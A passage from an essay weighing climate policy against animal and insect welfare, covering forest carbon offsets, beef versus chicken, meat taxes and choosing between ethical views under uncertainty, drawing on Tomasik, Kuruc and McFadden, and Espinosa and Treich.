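The result is most sensitive to how long warming lasts. Counting only one year of effects is probably far too little, as Tomasik admits. It makes more sense to compare the effects of the carbon and the forest in a typical later year. The ecologists whom Budolfson and Spears consulted guessed that 4 °C of warming would raise insect numbers by 20%. On that guess, releasing the 800 tonnes would add about 18 million insects in every later year and keeping the forest would add 20 million, so the two effects nearly cancel.

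If we use Tomasik's odds, 45% for a 20% fall and 55% for a 20% rise, the expected increase from the carbon shrinks to 1.8 million insects a year. The forest then adds eleven times as many, so his conclusion holds over the longer timescale, but only because he is so unsure how warming affects insects. Somebody confident that a warmer world will have many more insects would not have this reason to reject the offset. Assuming a larger world population of insects wouldn't strengthen the case for the offset much, because the number in the forest would presumably be larger too.

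The state of the cleared land matters just as much. A maize field might have far fewer insects than the forest it replaced, but a damp pasture full of dung might not. Tomasik cites no count comparing the same site before and after clearing. The calculation also leaves out the pain that clearing causes possums and other animals.

Some readers will reject the calculation's assumptions about insects. If insects' lives are good, protecting the forest adds 20 million good insect-lives a year, and the argument supports buying the offset. If insects feel nothing, only the larger animals count, and the evidence on whether their lives are good is mixed. For people who count only suffering, the insects are a reason against protecting the forest if they can suffer at all.

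The moral weight given to an insect matters more than any of this. The 20 million insects come to 25,000 for each tonne stored. Suppose a year of human life is worth $100,000 and the insects' lives are as bad as their best possible lives would be good. If welfare rises in proportion to the number of neurons, the insects' suffering amounts to about $2,900 of harm per tonne every year. If it rises with the square of that number, the harm is a third of a cent. No benefit to people could justify the offset under the first assumption, while under the second even someone sure that insects live in misery could ignore them.

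### A question on a forum

Carbon offsets pose a problem for people who want to balance their emissions but believe that nature contains more suffering than happiness. Writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2025), Matthew Adelstein, who wrote *Against Nature*, asked the readers of an online forum *Where To Offset Carbon Without Increasing Wild Animal Suffering?* Adelstein opposes climate change because warmer climates have more insects, but fears that paying to preserve the Amazon would produce even more.

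A reader, Abraham Rowe, replied that hardly anyone can justify a view on whether warming increases the number of animals. Most of the affected animals may live in water, where the long-run effects are unknown. Changes in land use might matter more to insects than temperature does, and species that cope well with erratic weather might flourish for centuries. Adelstein guessed that climate change had a 58% chance of being bad in the long run. When Rowe asked where the number came from, Adelstein said it was based on "vibes", since 60 felt too high and 55 too low.

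With odds of 58 to 42 in Tomasik's formula, the stored carbon avoids 160 million insect-years instead of 100 million, and the forest takes eight years instead of five to cancel them. The odds would have to be far more lopsided for the offset to prevent more insect-years than the forest adds. Rowe's doubts weaken the case for counting insects in climate policy more than they weaken the case against forest offsets. If habitat matters more to insects than temperature does, the forest's effect on habitat is more important than the carbon it stores.

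Rowe also questioned the aim of having fewer animals. If we don't know whether their lives are good, it may be wiser to look for ways of improving them, since that helps in either case. Vaccinating animals against a painful disease is a gain whether their lives are happy or miserable on average, but clearing their habitat is a gain only if their lives are miserable.

Other readers' suggestions included air capture and charities that promote clean energy but do not preserve habitat. Tomasik had recommended the same kind of charity, arguing that a dollar usually achieves more when spent on advocacy than on direct work. One reader, who works for a group that studies insect farming, said that meal from farmed insects has 5 to 13 times the climate impact of soybean meal. Opposing such farms would therefore reduce both emissions and the number of insects.

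Tomasik is less sure about buying offsets that do not involve forests. Someone who pays to have methane burned may use up the cheap opportunities and push the next buyer towards forests, though the extra demand might instead help methane projects grow. He does not have this worry about driving less or saving energy at home.

### Beef or chicken

The same conflict arises in the choice of meat. Beef has by far the largest climate footprint of the common meats, so people who want to help the climate often eat chicken instead. In Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact* (2024), Hannah Ritchie calculates that this switch cuts the footprint of a burger by about 80% but kills around 200 times as many animals. A chicken provides about 1.7 kilograms of meat and a cow about 360. The meat that the average person in the European Union eats in a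 year would take about 40 chickens or less than a sixth of a cow.

The number of deaths is only part of the problem, because most chickens also have worse lives than beef cattle. Ritchie cites a British comparison in which chicken farms failed most of the minimum standards for a good life, while beef farms met all but one.

Kuruc and McFadden (2023), in *Monetizing the externalities of animal agriculture*, estimated both harms in dollars. They added farm animals to the climate model DICE and gave an animal's welfare the same weight as a person's. They assumed that a life with the welfare of a person living on $1.90 a day is neither better nor worse than not existing, and that a factory-farmed animal is as badly off as a person living on $1 a day. The table gives their results for 20 grams of protein, roughly one hamburger.

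| Meat | Time an animal lives to produce it | Climate cost | Cost to the animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 15 hours | $0.17 | $56.14 |
| Pork | 9 hours | $0.03 | $32.76 |
| Chicken | 90 hours | $0.01 | $325.34 |

Chicken ranks worst because each bird provides so little meat. The meat an average American eats in a year does about $122,800 of harm, of which climate damage accounts for $47. The sums are so large partly because Kuruc and McFadden convert welfare into money by asking how much world output would have to grow to make up for an animal's bad year. The average person is much richer than someone on $1 a day, so an extra dollar adds little to human welfare, and it takes more than $30,000 to make up for each year of a farm animal's life.

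Kuruc and McFadden tested how far they would have to change their assumptions before beef became worse than chicken. They had to cut the estimated harm to animals to 1% of the original figure and also raise the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide to around $1,000. With the harm to animals at 5%, the figure for a tonne had to be near $7,000, which is more than they had seen anyone propose.

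This test changes the weight of all animals together, but people who weigh animals by their neurons give a cow more weight than a chicken. In a later paper on meat taxes, Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich estimate that a chicken has 1/285 of a person's capacity for welfare and a cow more than ten times as much as a chicken. With those weights, Kuruc and McFadden's cost to animals falls to $1.14 for a serving of chicken and about $2 for a serving of beef. If cows live as badly as chickens, beef is then worse even before counting its effect on the climate. Kuruc and McFadden assume that all farm animals are equally badly off, but they note that most researchers think beef cattle live better than chickens. The case for preferring beef therefore depends either on giving a cow less than about six times the weight of a chicken or on the cow's better life.

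### When a farm animal's life is worth living

Kuruc and McFadden's costs become benefits if farm animals have lives worth living. Their model would then favour raising far more animals despite the extra warming, though they put little trust in this part of it. The same condition matters in Espinosa and Treich's *Animal welfare* (2020), where a planner chooses how many animals people eat and how much to spend on each animal's living conditions, and gives animals' welfare a weight between 0 and 1. A higher weight always leads the planner to spend more on living conditions. It leads to more meat if the animals' lives are then worth living, and to less if they are not.

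In their numerical example, the planner has each person eat 4.3 animals when animal welfare has a weight of 0.1. At 0.37, the animals' lives are exactly neutral and the number falls to 2.7. At 0.9, the animals live so well that the number rises to 10.5. Someone who cares a great deal about animals could therefore favour more meat than someone who cares only a little, so long as the animals lived well. Strict negative utilitarians would disagree, because even a comfortable cow suffers at times. So would animal rights theorists, who think killing the cow wrongs her.

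Espinosa and Treich also asked 223 people in France whether the life of a chicken raised for meat was worth living under seven sets of conditions. Under the three harshest, all standard in French farming, fewer than 5% of the students agreed that it was, and none of the animal activists or experts in animal ethics did. The share of farm-animal experts who agreed rose from 16% to 63% at the best of the intensive conditions. Most activists agreed only when the chicken died naturally at age six. The farm-animal experts know most about chickens, but many work for the industry. Students who often ate white meat also gave higher ratings, so people's answers may partly reflect what they want to believe about their own meals.

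### Taxing meat

If the price of meat leaves out the harm of a life worse than nothing, a government could tax meat to include it. Espinosa and Treich (2024), in *The Animal-Welfare Levy*, scored the lives of farm animals in France by how well farmers meet the animals' basic needs, such as freedom from pain and room to behave naturally. The right tax on an animal equals the amount by which its life is worse than nothing, and becomes a subsidy if its life is good. In their more cautious version, the tax is €13.58 a kilogram for chicken and €11.07 for pork, while beef from cattle raised for meat gets a subsidy of €18.86.

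Espinosa and Treich also simulated a climate tax of €1.70 a kilogram on beef alone. People bought 19.2% less beef, 0.8% more chicken and 0.9% more pork. Pollution fell, but total welfare fell too, mainly because there were fewer beef cattle, which they think have good lives. The extra chickens contributed much less to the fall. Someone who thinks nothing is lost when a happy animal never exists would leave out the missing cattle and weigh the cleaner air against the misery of the extra chickens and pigs, which could make the tax worthwhile.

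In the Environmental Law Institute's *A Tax on Meat?* (2026), the law professor Daniel Hemel warns that taxing livestock emissions could lead farmers to raise more chickens. Denmark plans to tax these emissions from 2030 and may exempt poultry as a minor source. Hemel cites an estimate that a 1% rise in the price of beef would lead American farmers to raise at least 12 million more chickens a year. He wants such taxes to include poultry, to charge more for chicken because of how the birds live, and to use some of the money to make plant-based food cheaper.

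A broad tax might avoid the problem. Zeijmans (2024) modelled a carbon tax on all the main meats in the United States and found that people would eat less beef, chicken, pork and farmed fish, because the higher price of chicken outweighed the switch from beef. Faunalytics' *Quantifying the Small Body Problem* combined experiments on campaigns that ask people to eat less meat and found no overall evidence that they make people eat more chicken or fish, but results varied widely, so some campaigns may still have that effect.

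Farmers can also improve chickens' lives while adding few emissions compared with a switch to beef. According to a Swedish study summarised in Faunalytics' *Chicken Welfare Versus Emissions*, chicken from farms with better conditions still causes 17 to 19 times fewer emissions than beef. Someone who eats chicken instead of beef to reduce emissions could therefore buy slower-growing birds and keep nearly all of the climate benefit.

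Beef's land use gives pluralists another reason to avoid it. The World Resources Institute reports that beef needs seven times as much land as chicken per gram of protein, and the farmer who cleared the hectare of rainforest wanted it for pasture. A pluralist who cares most about species may therefore prefer chicken, even though more farm animals suffer for it. But if insects' lives are bad and count for much, clearing the forest is a benefit, and beef's land use can make it the best choice for someone like Tomasik.

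Beans and tofu avoid most of these conflicts. Hemel puts the climate footprint of chicken at roughly 20 times that of tofu per serving, and farmers raise no animals to make tofu. The remaining objections are that some farm animals' lives may be good, and that unneeded farmland may return to forest, where insects may suffer.

### Choosing without knowing which account is right

William MacAskill and some other philosophers think that a person unsure which ethical account is right should weigh each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. Suppose she is choosing between a forest offset and burning methane at the same price, and that each tonne saved prevents $190 of harm to people. If pluralism is right, the forest tonne is worth $100 more than the methane tonne. If a suffering-focused view is right, it is worth $300 less. On the other two accounts they are worth the same. On this approach,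 she should choose the forest only if she thinks pluralism is more than three times as likely to be right as the suffering-focused view.

This method has a serious weakness. With one of the neuron weights, the insects in the forest do $2,900 of harm per tonne every year, and even a tiny chance that this is right would decide the matter, however confident she was in pluralism. The sums also assume that different theories measure value in the same units, which there is no obvious way to check. She could instead give each account a fixed share of her money or her votes, so that no account could win just because more is at stake under it. Under either method, burning methane from a rubbish tip does well because there is little objection to it on any of the accounts.

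Irreversible choices call for more care. Suppose a planner can clear a forest now or later. Its animals make the world better by 10 units a year if their lives are good and worse by 10 if they are bad, and scientists will find out which is true in thirty years. If she waits and the lives turn out to be bad, she has allowed a loss of 300 units and can then clear the forest. If they turn out to be good, she has gained 300 units and can keep the forest for another century, which adds 1,000. Clearing it now scores zero. Waiting is better if the chance that the lives are good is above about 19%, so she could have reason to wait even if she thinks they are probably bad.

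The example favors waiting, since in practice scientists may learn little in thirty years, and a government that has protected a forest for that long may never agree to clear it. But the example also leaves out the risk of extinctions, which gives pluralists a stronger reason to wait. The suffering during those thirty years cannot be undone either, but unlike an extinction, it does not stop anyone from choosing differently later.

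Tomasik has a different reason for cutting his own emissions, despite his doubts about the effect on wild animals. Climate change will probably hurt poor people through failed harvests, disease and rising seas, and many people want to prevent it. He argues that you should do what others want when it does little harm to your own values, because they may return the favour. He does not extend this argument to protecting rainforest, which he thinks would do his values serious harm.

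Pluralists and people with suffering-focused views could make larger bargains of this kind. Pluralists might support better conditions for chickens, which would hardly affect wild nature, and in return the others might support protecting the forests with the most species found nowhere else. Each side would give up something it cares about less for something it cares about more. Such a bargain needs people who keep their promises and remember favours. The possums and the chickens cannot take part, so they depend on whoever speaks for them.
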